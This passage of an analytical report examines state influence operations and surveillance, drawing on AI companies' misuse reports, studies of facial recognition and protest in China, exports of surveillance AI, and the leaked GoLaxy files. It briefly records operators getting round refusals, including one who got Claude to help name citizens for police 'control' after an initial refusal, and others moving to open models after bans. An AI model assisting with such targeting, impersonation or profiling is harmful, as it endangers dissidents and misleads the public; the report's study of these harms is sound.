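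The MEK-linked operation raises a different problem because part of it targeted a small number of people. The operators scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, these contacts did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people, and sent one invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

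Thirty people count for very little on a scale that measures reach. But a message that seems to come from a friend may be far more believable than a broadcast, and someone in Iran who acts on it could be taking a serious risk. The rating of Two describes the group's media output and doesn't measure whether the conversations worked.

The operation that Anthropic links to the Emirates has the same feature. It ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, but it also compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. It ghost-wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, meant to sound like independent local witnesses to the war in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm whether the files or the testimony reached their intended recipients. If any of them had changed a vote or a UN finding, that might have mattered more than all the fake accounts'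 posts.

OpenAI also could assess only part of an operation that ran an X account called Focus Lens News. It rated the operation's public activity at the low end of Category Two, but said it had too little evidence to assess the operation's social engineering, meaning its attempts to trick particular people.

### How outsiders got into the news

The ChatGPT records are a better test of the power view, because several of the operators in them owned no established outlet in the country they targeted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them, each on a different X account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

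The account that posted the first of those two tweets had over 600,000 followers, and the account that posted the second had 827. The larger account had roughly 700 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views. The tweets were not identical, and six posts are a tiny sample, but the same model wrote all six for the same user at the same time. OpenAI reasonably concludes that account size probably mattered more than the use of AI.

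Operators can also reach an audience that someone else has built, such as a news site's readers. In another February case, accounts in several countries defended an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina. Their Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but regional Argentine news sites published some of their articles. Another operation, probably Russian, did poorly on Facebook but much better with commentary attributed to a "Dr Manuel Godsin", who apparently doesn't exist. Investigators found 53 articles online under that byline, many of them on African news websites.

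OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes a more elaborate version, in which Russian operators whom the company named "Dark Clark" controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented persona. Much of their work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some aimed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The company rated the operation Category Five, the highest level it had yet disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

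Dark Clark didn't rely on AI for most of its content. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, but they also used it to make fake leaked documents. The research centre had real employees in Latin America, who seem to have done the work in good faith without knowing who their employer was (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what the centre published was apparently their own research.

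The October report also covers an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to edit and pitch articles under the names of invented journalists. Real outlets published nearly 100 of these articles, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). Operators have reason to exaggerate their success to their bosses, so their claims need checking. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says OpenAI investigated and found that campaigns to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts.

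Two other reports from 2026 describe operations that never got that far. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed AI data centres for Americans' electricity bills. The users behind it probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that was favourable to Russia. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on its website were copies of work published elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute disputed press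 coverage of these findings but did not address UNICEF's denial that the two were partners.

| Operation | How its material spread furthest | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark", Latin America | Stories in established news outlets | Five |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader, Argentina | Articles on regional news sites | Low Four |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin", Africa | Articles on news websites | Low Four |
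| Rybar's content farm | Large accounts on X and Telegram | High Three |
| International Burke Institute | Telegram channels, mostly with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
| Posts about US data centres and tariffs | Posts on X with little or no engagement | One |

These results count against the simplest version of the power view, which predicts that outsiders without a channel of their own will do much worse than people who own one. Outsiders matched or beat the Russian radio operation's rating by getting editors to publish their work. But the ratings don't prove that they had a similar audience, because one article on a small regional website and a daily radio programme can both count as Category Four.

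These cases fit Simon and Altay's argument that the source matters more than the quality of the fake. A newsroom that checks whether its contributors exist would have stopped Dr Godsin, even without any protection of readers' personal data. This supports treating the information ecosystem as a main vulnerability in countries with many independent outlets. Better checking helps little where a government or its foreign ally runs the station, because the editors work for the people who planted the story.

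### From watching people to manipulating them

Anthropic's surveillance cases mostly involve governments trying to find out what their critics are doing, and some involve nothing more. The Malian platform mentioned earlier, Lakana 360, covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Its features include recognising a person's voice across SIM cards, flagging people who use encryption and inferring secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the consultant who built the platform dropped that requirement from the component that writes dossiers. Anthropic doesn't describe anyone using the dossiers for propaganda. Coercion seems the more likely use, because Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented detentions and abductions of opposition figures and journalists in Mali.

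The same is true of three Chinese users linked to local police and state security. One worked for a municipal cyber police unit and automated its daily monitoring of politically sensitive posts. Another got Claude, which had at first refused, to help name ten private citizens for "control". The term covers intercepting people on their way to file complaints, summoning them for coercive questioning and watching their movements. The third, a state security bureau, produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and wrote a manual so colleagues could do the same work.

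Other cases come closer to manipulation. The Chinese religious affairs office described earlier, for example, requires analysts to fill in a template for each target, listing scandals and *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", meaning leverage that the state could use. The target might be a Catholic cardinal, a leader of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan or a private citizen. Nobody has published evidence of what happened to these files, but the office presumably meant to use the leverage it collected.

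Anthropic also found a commercial platform, apparently run by the Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor S2T, that connected monitoring to propaganda. The platform sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and politics, then generated Arabic briefings that tracked public sentiment and recommended counternarratives. The operator was also preparing more than 255 fake accounts. This resembles the feedback loop that makes surveillance useful to a propagandist, and the GoLaxy documents describe a similar combination. But the platform was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account, so it had no results to measure.

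The clearest case of surveillance turning into manipulation was in Syria. A Chinese operator, probably a contractor for state security (though Anthropic has low confidence in that), wanted information about Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army. The operator collected conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to pick out people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Claude then helped write messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator didn't speak, and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator offered to pay people for reporting on the Uyghur units.

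In this case, the operator used personal data to choose whom to approach and what to offer, a larger role than such data played in any experiment on political opinions. Anthropic describes live conversations but no successful recruitment, so the case is evidence of how an operator uses personal data, but not of how well it works.

The operator also singled out targets with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. This personal information becomes leverage only because the Chinese state has power over those relatives, and Anthropic points out that using it would require help from China's domestic security services.

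The February report on ChatGPT misuse describes a similar approach to American officials. Users whose accounts probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write emails from a front company, inviting state-level officials and policy analysts to take well-paid consulting work. For one target, the user gave ChatGPT screenshots of the person's LinkedIn profile and asked it to tailor the message. This case resembles the earlier example of the invented port official, except that the data came from a page the target had published, so a ban on data brokers would not have affected it. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone sent the emails, and it found no evidence of a reply.

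It also found signs that, within a single Chinese programme, pressure on individuals worked better than mass posting. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the police called "cyber special operations". According to one report, a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had passed the fairly modest threshold of 300 shares or comments.

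In the campaigns against individual dissidents, operators spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for one living activist, and said they had posed as US immigration officials to warn another that their public statements were illegal. The user claimed in reports that some dissidents lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. OpenAI couldn't verify most of this, and at least three of the targeted accounts were still active at the end of November 2025. Some of these tactics are also intimidation rather than manipulation. Still, OpenAI thinks the claims should be taken seriously, and they suggest that a ranking based on public engagement would miss the most damaging part of the programme.

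Google's records focus more on individuals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found that AI had made attackers more productive at researching targets and at social engineering. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes a Chinese group that used Gemini to compile information on specific people in Pakistan. Security Affairs, a cybersecurity news site, describes attackers holding realistic conversations over several messages to win a target's trust before sending malware. By May, Google was describing a shift from early experiments to industrial-scale use.

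Most of these attackers want access to a computer, not a change of opinion. But tricking an official into opening a file takes much the same knowledge about the official as tricking them into signing a contract. Google's cases look different partly because they come from investigations of hacking as well as from activity on Gemini. Someone who read only Google's reports would probably rank personal data higher than someone who read only the influence chapter of Anthropic's.

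### Cheaper surveillance, familiar targets

Jacob Klein of Anthropic thinks AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom states target, and the cases mostly fit his view. In them, China's security services watched Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong and Hong Kong democrats, and Iran's watched minorities and opponents abroad. Both watched these groups long before language models existed.

This evidence is circular, though, because investigators often recognise a state operation partly by its targets. An account that monitors Tibetan exiles and uses official Chinese terminology is easy to attribute to China, but one that monitors people no government is known to care about may look like market research. New kinds of target could therefore be missing from the records.

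Producing dossiers faster can also let a state watch more people, even if it targets the same groups. An office that needs a week of an analyst's time for each dossier has to concentrate on bishops and party leaders, but if a dossier takes minutes, the office can also compile one on a college teacher. The people under surveillance in Anthropic's report include a Falun Gong-affiliated instructor, and Mali's platform can produce a dossier on any phone number in the country. If surveillance matters because it exposes more people to tailored pressure, Klein's observation is less reassuring than it first sounds.

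### What happens after a ban

Every operation in these records led to account bans, but the work often continued. Klein told Axios that the company had seen users move to open-source models once its safeguards or bans became too much trouble. In Mali, Claude had only helped design the platform, which already ran on local models inside the security service's own systems, so the ban stopped further engineering help but did not affect the finished product.

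The Chinese law enforcement user is the best-documented example. In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead by other means. The reports also mentioned tests of Chinese open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm the tests. The campaign achieved almost nothing. Videos investigators found on one YouTube channel had at most four views each.

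Some operators return after being banned. The one in Bangladesh went through 29 Claude accounts, and a tip about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban exposed the Kenyan marketer. Others use several companies' products at once, as the user behind Dr Godsin did with ChatGPT and Gemini.

Open models have not entirely replaced the American ones. The two Chinese campaigns in the June report used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy, and OpenAI doesn't know why they preferred it to a Chinese model. Convenience and quality are plausible reasons. If so, a ban has some value while the alternatives are worse, but that value will shrink as they improve.

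Comparing the vulnerabilities requires knowing what an operator still has after a ban. The Russian operator in Bangui lost a fast and cheap way to produce text, but the radio station is still there. Mali's security service still has access to the phone networks, and whoever holds the Malaysian voter records can load them into another model. An operator like LKM, whose only asset was a large supply of text, loses more, at least until it finds another supplier. Bans by AI companies therefore hinder the operators who were reaching the fewest people most.

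### Who ends up in the records

Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel misuse it has found, rather than typical examples. They are therefore good evidence that a kind of misuse is possible, but not of how common it is. Ranking by frequency would require knowing which cases the company left out and which it never noticed.

A program that requests fixed batches of 15 headlines and three fake stories, as the one in Bangladesh did, is easier to notice than someone who asks for help with a polite email to one official, because the program's requests form an obvious pattern. OpenAI admits that some of the requests behind the fake consulting offers looked like plausible attempts to draft recruitment invitations.

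Suppose 100 operators use a chatbot to research and approach individuals, and the company detects 5% of them. Another 20 use it to write for state media, and the company detects half. Its records will show five cases of individual targeting and ten of writing for state media, even though individual targeting is five times as common. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but if companies detect a smaller share of individual targeting than of state media writing, their records will make personal data look less important than it is.

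The move to other models also distorts which actors appear in the records. Governments with the staff and computers to run their own models need Claude or ChatGPT least, and they also have the most power and surveillance capacity. If they leave, a growing share of the recorded cases will come from contractors, exile groups and lone marketers. If a future report contains fewer state security cases, states may have stopped misusing AI, or they may have switched to a model nobody else can monitor.

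Companies also have a stake in what they report. OpenAI's June report covers campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself, and a company that wants to build data centres benefits if people associate opposition to them with China. OpenAI was fairly restrained here, since it rated the activity at the bottom of the scale and found no sign that it had shifted public opinion, but it also chose which of its cases to publish.

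A company could reduce the problem by publishing a count of all the accounts it bans for influence operations, including the unremarkable ones, broken down by type of target and whether the user worked from profiles of individuals. That would be more useful for ranking vulnerabilities than another collection of striking cases, although it would still leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

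## Cross-country and historical studies of surveillance and state control

AI companies' records show governments building surveillance tools, but they rarely show whether the tools work. Economists and political scientists have tested statistically whether such tools work, mostly in China, by comparing many places over several years. They found that police facial recognition makes protest less likely, and that arrests of activists rise after a county installs surveillance cameras. They did not measure whether surveillance makes propaganda more convincing, so their findings are much better evidence about coercion than about manipulation.

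### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other, with AI helping the regime keep control and the regime's spending helping AI companies innovate.

The study uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. It also matches almost three million government contracts with a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, which yields 28,023 contracts between those firms and the police or other security agencies. In one, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

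Police bought more of this AI in the three months after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings. But unrest and purchases could rise together for other reasons, such as a city getting richer. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only unrest that they could predict from the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether a city has a protest too, but police have no reason to buy software because of a storm. Police also bought more after unrest predicted this way, so the unrest probably caused the purchases.

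It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they already have trouble, so a city with an effective system may still have more protests than a quiet town without one. The researchers therefore tested whether weather that favours protest led to fewer additional protests in prefectures whose police already had more AI. For example, if such weather normally adds four protests in a city but only three in an otherwise similar city whose police have more AI, the AI may have prevented the fourth.

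| What the prefecture had already bought | Effect of one standard deviation more on weather-driven unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | Cut by about a quarter |
| Facial recognition and cameras for the police | Cut by more than half |
| Cameras for the police, considered alone | No reliable reduction |
| Facial recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No reliable reduction |

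The first result is statistically borderline. It narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold in the simplest version of the analysis and passes it after an adjustment for population. A second weakness is that police forces' AI purchases, unlike the weather, are not random. A force that buys AI may be improving in other ways too, and Beraja and colleagues found that these forces also hired fewer officers a year later and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. The last row of the table eases this concern, because a generally well-run local government would probably buy AI for its hospitals as well. The researchers also found no sign that past unrest or local leaders' hopes of promotion explained the pattern.

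The reduction applies only to the unrest that weather causes. Beraja and colleagues don't believe AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

The study found that in the two years after a firm won its first security contract in a part of China with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firm became three times as likely to begin exporting. One probable reason is that these contracts give firms access to government data, such as street video, for training their algorithms. If so, political repression in China helps firms develop technology that other governments can then buy.

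*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, reached a similar conclusion about cameras using different data. It used 8.2 million street-level photographs to map China's cameras and compared the map with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense, but camera density alone made no reliable difference to a city's total. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved a few streets away. This is a correlation, but it supports the idea that surveillance works mainly by helping police identify whom to stop, and much less by making people feel watched.

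### From recognition to prediction

Most of this evidence concerns facial recognition from before 2020, and current systems can combine far more kinds of data. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025) describes Chinese "city brains", which go well beyond cameras. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) examines internal documents from the Chinese company Geedge Networks, whose researchers explored using language models to combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing. They wanted to predict what "harmful" individuals would do next and with whom. The documents show what the company was trying to build, but they don't establish that the predictions were accurate.

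Predicting dissent is difficult because serious opponents are rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, calls the resulting problem "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". In a city of a million people, 100 of whom would organise a protest, a system that catches 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else will list 90 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people. If the police arrest everyone on the list, they will make a lot of new enemies. A stricter system that wrongly flags only 0.1% but catches half of the organisers will still list about 1,000 innocent people and will miss 50 organisers. Better technology improves these numbers, but the police still have to choose which kind of mistake to make more often.

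### Arrests in place of welfare

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) explains why dictators want information about individuals so badly. People who hate a regime usually hide it, so the government can't distinguish its committed opponents from people who are mildly unhappy. It therefore relies on co-optation, which means winning support with benefits, and pays for ones that please nearly everyone, such as clinics and help for farmers. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them becomes cheaper.

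Suppose a county has 100 potential organisers and 10,000 people who might follow them. Keeping each follower content costs $100, or $1 million in total. An arrest costs $2,000, so arresting the organisers would cost only $200,000, but the police have to know who they are. Without that information, they would have to arrest all 10,100 people, which would cost $20.2 million and cause a great deal of anger.

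Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that links population records, internet monitoring and identity checks in hotels and stations. When a blacklisted person books a train to Beijing to deliver a petition, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare counties that had it with counties that did not yet have it.

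After the first phase, security spending rose between 3.6% and 11.6% more in counties with a completed system. Spending is a rough measure of repression because some of it may pay for the surveillance itself, so the number of political prisoners is a better one. In a later phase, 660 counties and districts piloted street cameras linked to the system, and the number of political prisoners there almost doubled compared with other counties. The increase was about one prisoner a year for every ten counties, or roughly 66 a year across all the pilot areas. That is tiny for a country of China's size, which fits the theory, in which a government needs to remove only a few people.

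Xu also found that welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, so even people the police never bothered may have been worse off. By 2017 the gap in prisoner numbers had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of known dissidents or people may have learned to hide, but the data can't show which.

Governments made similar choices long before AI. Xu cites a comparison of the Bulgarian and Iraqi security services, in which Bulgaria moved from mass repression to surveillance and selective arrests because its service had more detailed information about individuals.

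### Rulers who persuade

Some autocrats depend much more on manipulation. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many modern dictators survive by convincing the public that they are competent, and that visible violence would spoil this image. Its examples include Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, Hungary under Viktor Orbán and Russia in Vladimir Putin's earlier years.

"Informational Autocrats", by Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, uses data on political killings and prisoners under leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Among leaders who took power in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of leaders who took power in the 1970s to 16% of those who did so in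 the 2000s. Human rights groups report abuses more thoroughly than they used to, so the real decline is probably larger than these figures show.

The decline is well documented, but its explanation is harder to prove. Guriev and Treisman support it with opinion surveys. In democracies, highly educated people approve of their government more than others do, while in autocracies they tend to be more critical and more aware of censorship. This is consistent with propaganda working on the general public but not on better-informed people.

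These rulers' most important tool is control of the media. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. When an aide suggested death threats against a television magnate, Montesinos chose instead to strip the man of his Peruvian citizenship, and he lost control of his station under the limits on foreign ownership of media. Neither method required profiling the viewers. This supports treating power structures as the main vulnerability when a government manipulates its own citizens.

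Rulers can also go back to force. Guriev and Treisman mention Turkey, which detained tens of thousands of people after the attempted coup of 2016. Guriev wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that Putin gave up the manipulation model after the invasion of Ukraine failed to bring a quick victory, and turned to fear, censorship and crude repression. Treisman wrote in The Conversation in 2025 that China and North Korea still rule through fear and surveillance. China also produces enormous amounts of propaganda, so a state can use both fear and manipulation. But Guriev and Treisman do not use the countries best known for surveillance as examples of rule by manipulation.

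### Silence and self-censorship

*Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that constant monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules because they regulate themselves and watch each other. It also argues that the effect fades as people get used to being watched and judge the risk of breaking a rule more realistically.

Awareness can also make people resent surveillance. Chen and Zhan's *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025) reports two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China. Support for digital surveillance fell when participants were aware that the state meant to use it to monitor or repress citizens. The true drop may be larger, since people who have just thought about state monitoring may hesitate to criticise it in a survey. Guo and Kostka point out in *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025) that researchers know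 less about such reactions than about how surveillance affects institutions.

Someone who keeps quiet out of fear still believes what they believed before, so self-censorship is mainly a result of coercion. But it can also create a false consensus, because if everyone who dislikes the government stays silent, each of them may conclude that they are almost alone. AI swarms might create a similar false consensus by adding fake voices.

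Silence also makes surveillance less useful to propagandists, who need to know what people really think. In a related problem that political scientists call the "dictator's dilemma", repression hides discontent from the ruler, who may become less secure as a result. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that heavy repression also leaves the opposition unsure how popular the ruler is. Covert monitoring of private messages would give a propagandist more candid data than visible cameras, at least until people found out about it.

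### Does surveillance enable manipulation?

Researchers have measured protests and arrests better than other outcomes, and these mostly reflect coercion. Surveillance could reduce the need for manipulation, because a government that can remove 100 organisers has less reason to win over 10,000 sympathisers with clinics or propaganda. Xu measured only welfare and other public services, so applying the theory to propaganda is speculative.

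Surveillance probably helps manipulation indirectly, by keeping coercion out of sight. A ruler who wants to look competent can't have soldiers shooting demonstrators on television. If the police know who the organisers are, they can prevent a demonstration by detaining them for a few days beforehand. Guriev and Treisman say that new surveillance technology has made this easier, and that authorities in Russia and Morocco use short detentions to disrupt opposition events. These are examples, however, and nobody has estimated how much such detentions help the government's reputation.

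There is good evidence that protest falls after monitoring expands, but less that monitoring improves propaganda. The GoLaxy documents and the S2T pilot in Anthropic's records show that companies want to sell monitoring for this purpose. However, no study has compared how persuasive a government's messages were before and after it expanded surveillance.

Surveillance may still be the most dangerous of the four candidates overall, because it can lead to prison, which harms a person more than a misleading article does. It belongs near the top of the list for someone who wants to protect people from their own government. But the evidence so far doesn't show that surveillance is the main vulnerability to manipulation, and it gives a defender worried about foreign propaganda little reason to start with surveillance.

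### Which governments buy surveillance AI

If surveillance technology weakened political institutions wherever it went, countries that imported it would become less democratic. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, starting with a list by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and then searching company websites and news reports. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215).

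Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, which suggests that the unrest prompted them. They also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest. Chinese construction investment did not increase, however, so the pattern doesn't simply reflect closer relations with China. Mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI in response to unrest.

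Beraja and colleagues found that election quality fell more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They don't claim that the imports caused the decline. They think a government that wants more control may both buy the technology and interfere with elections. The decline also appeared, less clearly, when such governments bought from the United States, so the buyer's intentions probably matter more than the seller's nationality.

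Only one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. This difference is based on only six transitions. If they had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the heavy importers would have had one or none about 11% of the time. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, goes further, arguing that researchers have substantially overstated China's export of digital repression.

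The deals could also matter for foreign manipulation if the seller gained access to data about the buyer's citizens. Beraja and colleagues recorded who bought from whom, but not who could see the data afterwards.

### Institutions or technology

Mature democracies bought surveillance AI in an average of 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for other countries. Yet Beraja and colleagues found no decline in election quality when mature democracies imported the technology from China. If the technology alone did the damage, these countries should have suffered at least as much as the others. A country's existing institutions therefore seem to explain what happens to its democracy better than the technology does.

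Capable organisations also matter for state control. The political scientist Minxin Pei told Cheung (2024) that control in China depends more on the Communist Party's human networks than on facial recognition, and argued in Kuo's interview *‘The Sentinel State’* (2024) that imported Chinese hardware alone won't reproduce the system. Steven Feldstein, writing for the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), similarly argues that digital tools can transform control in states with strong and repressive security agencies, such as China and Russia, but do less in states like Bangladesh or Uganda, whose security forces are less disciplined.

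The technology still matters. *AI-tocracy* and Xu's study both compare places within China, where the political system is the same, and both find that surveillance made a difference. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compares dictatorships across countries and also finds that digital repression lowers the risk of protest. Institutions seem to determine whether a government uses surveillance against its opponents, and the technology seems to determine how well that surveillance works.

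### How far this applies to democracies

Facial recognition can identify a protester as easily in London as in Shanghai, but the findings about arrests apply less well to democracies. They depend on police being able to detain an organiser before any crime has happened, without challenge from the courts or the press. None of these studies measured the effect of police facial recognition on protest in a democracy.

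Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, give a reason not to rely too much on the difference between democracies and autocracies. They compared six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both kinds of political system, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to vary greatly: authorities reused administrative data for policing, regulation had gaps, and staff ignored rules meant to keep humans in charge. Six selected cases can't show how common these problems are, or that they have the same consequences in Britain as in China.

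The methods of informational autocrats may transfer more easily, because they can work behind a democratic façade. *Trump's Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, a European Center for Populism Studies interview with Treisman, places Donald Trump's threats against journalists and universities within a global pattern of rulers trying to control narratives. Treisman also notes in The Conversation that most experts still consider the United States a democracy. This kind of pressure works through media owners and institutions, and doesn't require the government to know much about individual citizens.

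Democracies also can't assume that the institutions in place when they buy a surveillance system will still be there when someone misuses it. A city may install cameras under strict judicial supervision, but a later government that weakens the courts will inherit those cameras with less supervision.

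## Leaked files and election cases

A well-documented case supplies some of the context that experiments and company records leave out, such as who ordered an operation and what else was happening in the country. It usually can't show how people would have voted without the operation, so it is better evidence of how operators work than of how much they achieve.

### What GoLaxy collected

In April 2025, Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt University, followed a link from a colleague and found 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a little-known company in Beijing. Some pages had photographs of prominent Americans, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions appears to have leaked the files. Goldstein and the political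 scientist Brett Benson later released them publicly as *The GoLaxy Documents*.

GoLaxy's system collects 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, along with posts from Weibo, X and Facebook, to build profiles of individuals. The company claims to have profiles of 117 members of Congress, more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) describes the 117 as sitting lawmakers, while the New York Times says they include former ones. All those named in the files are Republicans, though the company probably tracked Democrats too.

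Nobody outside GoLaxy knows how detailed these profiles are or what the company does with them. A profile could contain only a photograph and a few public statements, or it could also list someone's debts and friendships. GoLaxy told the New York Times that its products rely mainly on open-source data and that it does not specially collect data on US officials. If the first claim is true, a ban on selling personal data would have made little difference, because politicians publish most of this material themselves.

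### What GoLaxy did with it

The documents describe three campaigns. In Hong Kong, GoLaxy tried to counter opposition to the 2020 national security law. It identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts, then spread messages that played down the dissent. During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies. In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, it recommended messages that could exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters.

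The Covid campaign seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the Chinese government to abandon the policy. That failure also suggests a limit to the power view, since even a government that controls the news has trouble persuading people that a lockdown they are living through is going well.

In Taiwan, the party Beijing opposed kept the presidency but lost its majority in the legislature. Former officials and experts disagree about whether GoLaxy's effort contributed, and it isn't clear that the company's automated system sent anyone a message. Other Chinese operators in the same election used tactics that didn't require information about individual voters. The Strategist's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* describes one network that used AI-generated presenters to promote a "secret history" of the outgoing president,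 and another that circulated supposedly leaked government documents and a fake DNA test.

Some accounts of GoLaxy exaggerate the role of AI. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy created fake personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and allegedly used the personas before the Taiwanese election and against opponents of the Hong Kong law. But DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after the election. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so much of the work they describe took place before modern chatbots existed or soon after they appeared.

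In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), Benson says the discovery showed that cost and human labour no longer limit propaganda, and Goldstein says nobody had tailored messages to individuals in this way before. The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy wanted to tailor messages this way and told clients it could, but poor evidence that it worked. The claim that its system had "already produced certain political effects" comes from the company itself, which had a commercial reason to make it. Schneier (2025), in *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, points out that sales targets and competitive bids shape propaganda as much as ideology does.

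GoLaxy denies that it built a bot network or did any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and says it is independent of the government. The denial is hard to believe in full because the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company, a state-controlled computing firm invested in it, and former US officials say American intelligence confirmed that it worked for China's main spy agency. GoLaxy also began deleting references to its national security work from its website after the New York Times asked for comment. But the former officials saw no evidence that GoLaxy had run an operation in the United States.

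### An industry built for use at home

Companies like GoLaxy are common in China. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes a large "public sentiment" industry that grew quickly after 2016, when the central government made official bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to online criticism. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now pay companies to warn them when complaints begin to spread. Many of these companies have ties to state media or research institutes. GoLaxy is fairly small for its ambitions. *GoLaxy in the News* (The Wire China, 2025) gives its value as $44.2 million in August 2022.

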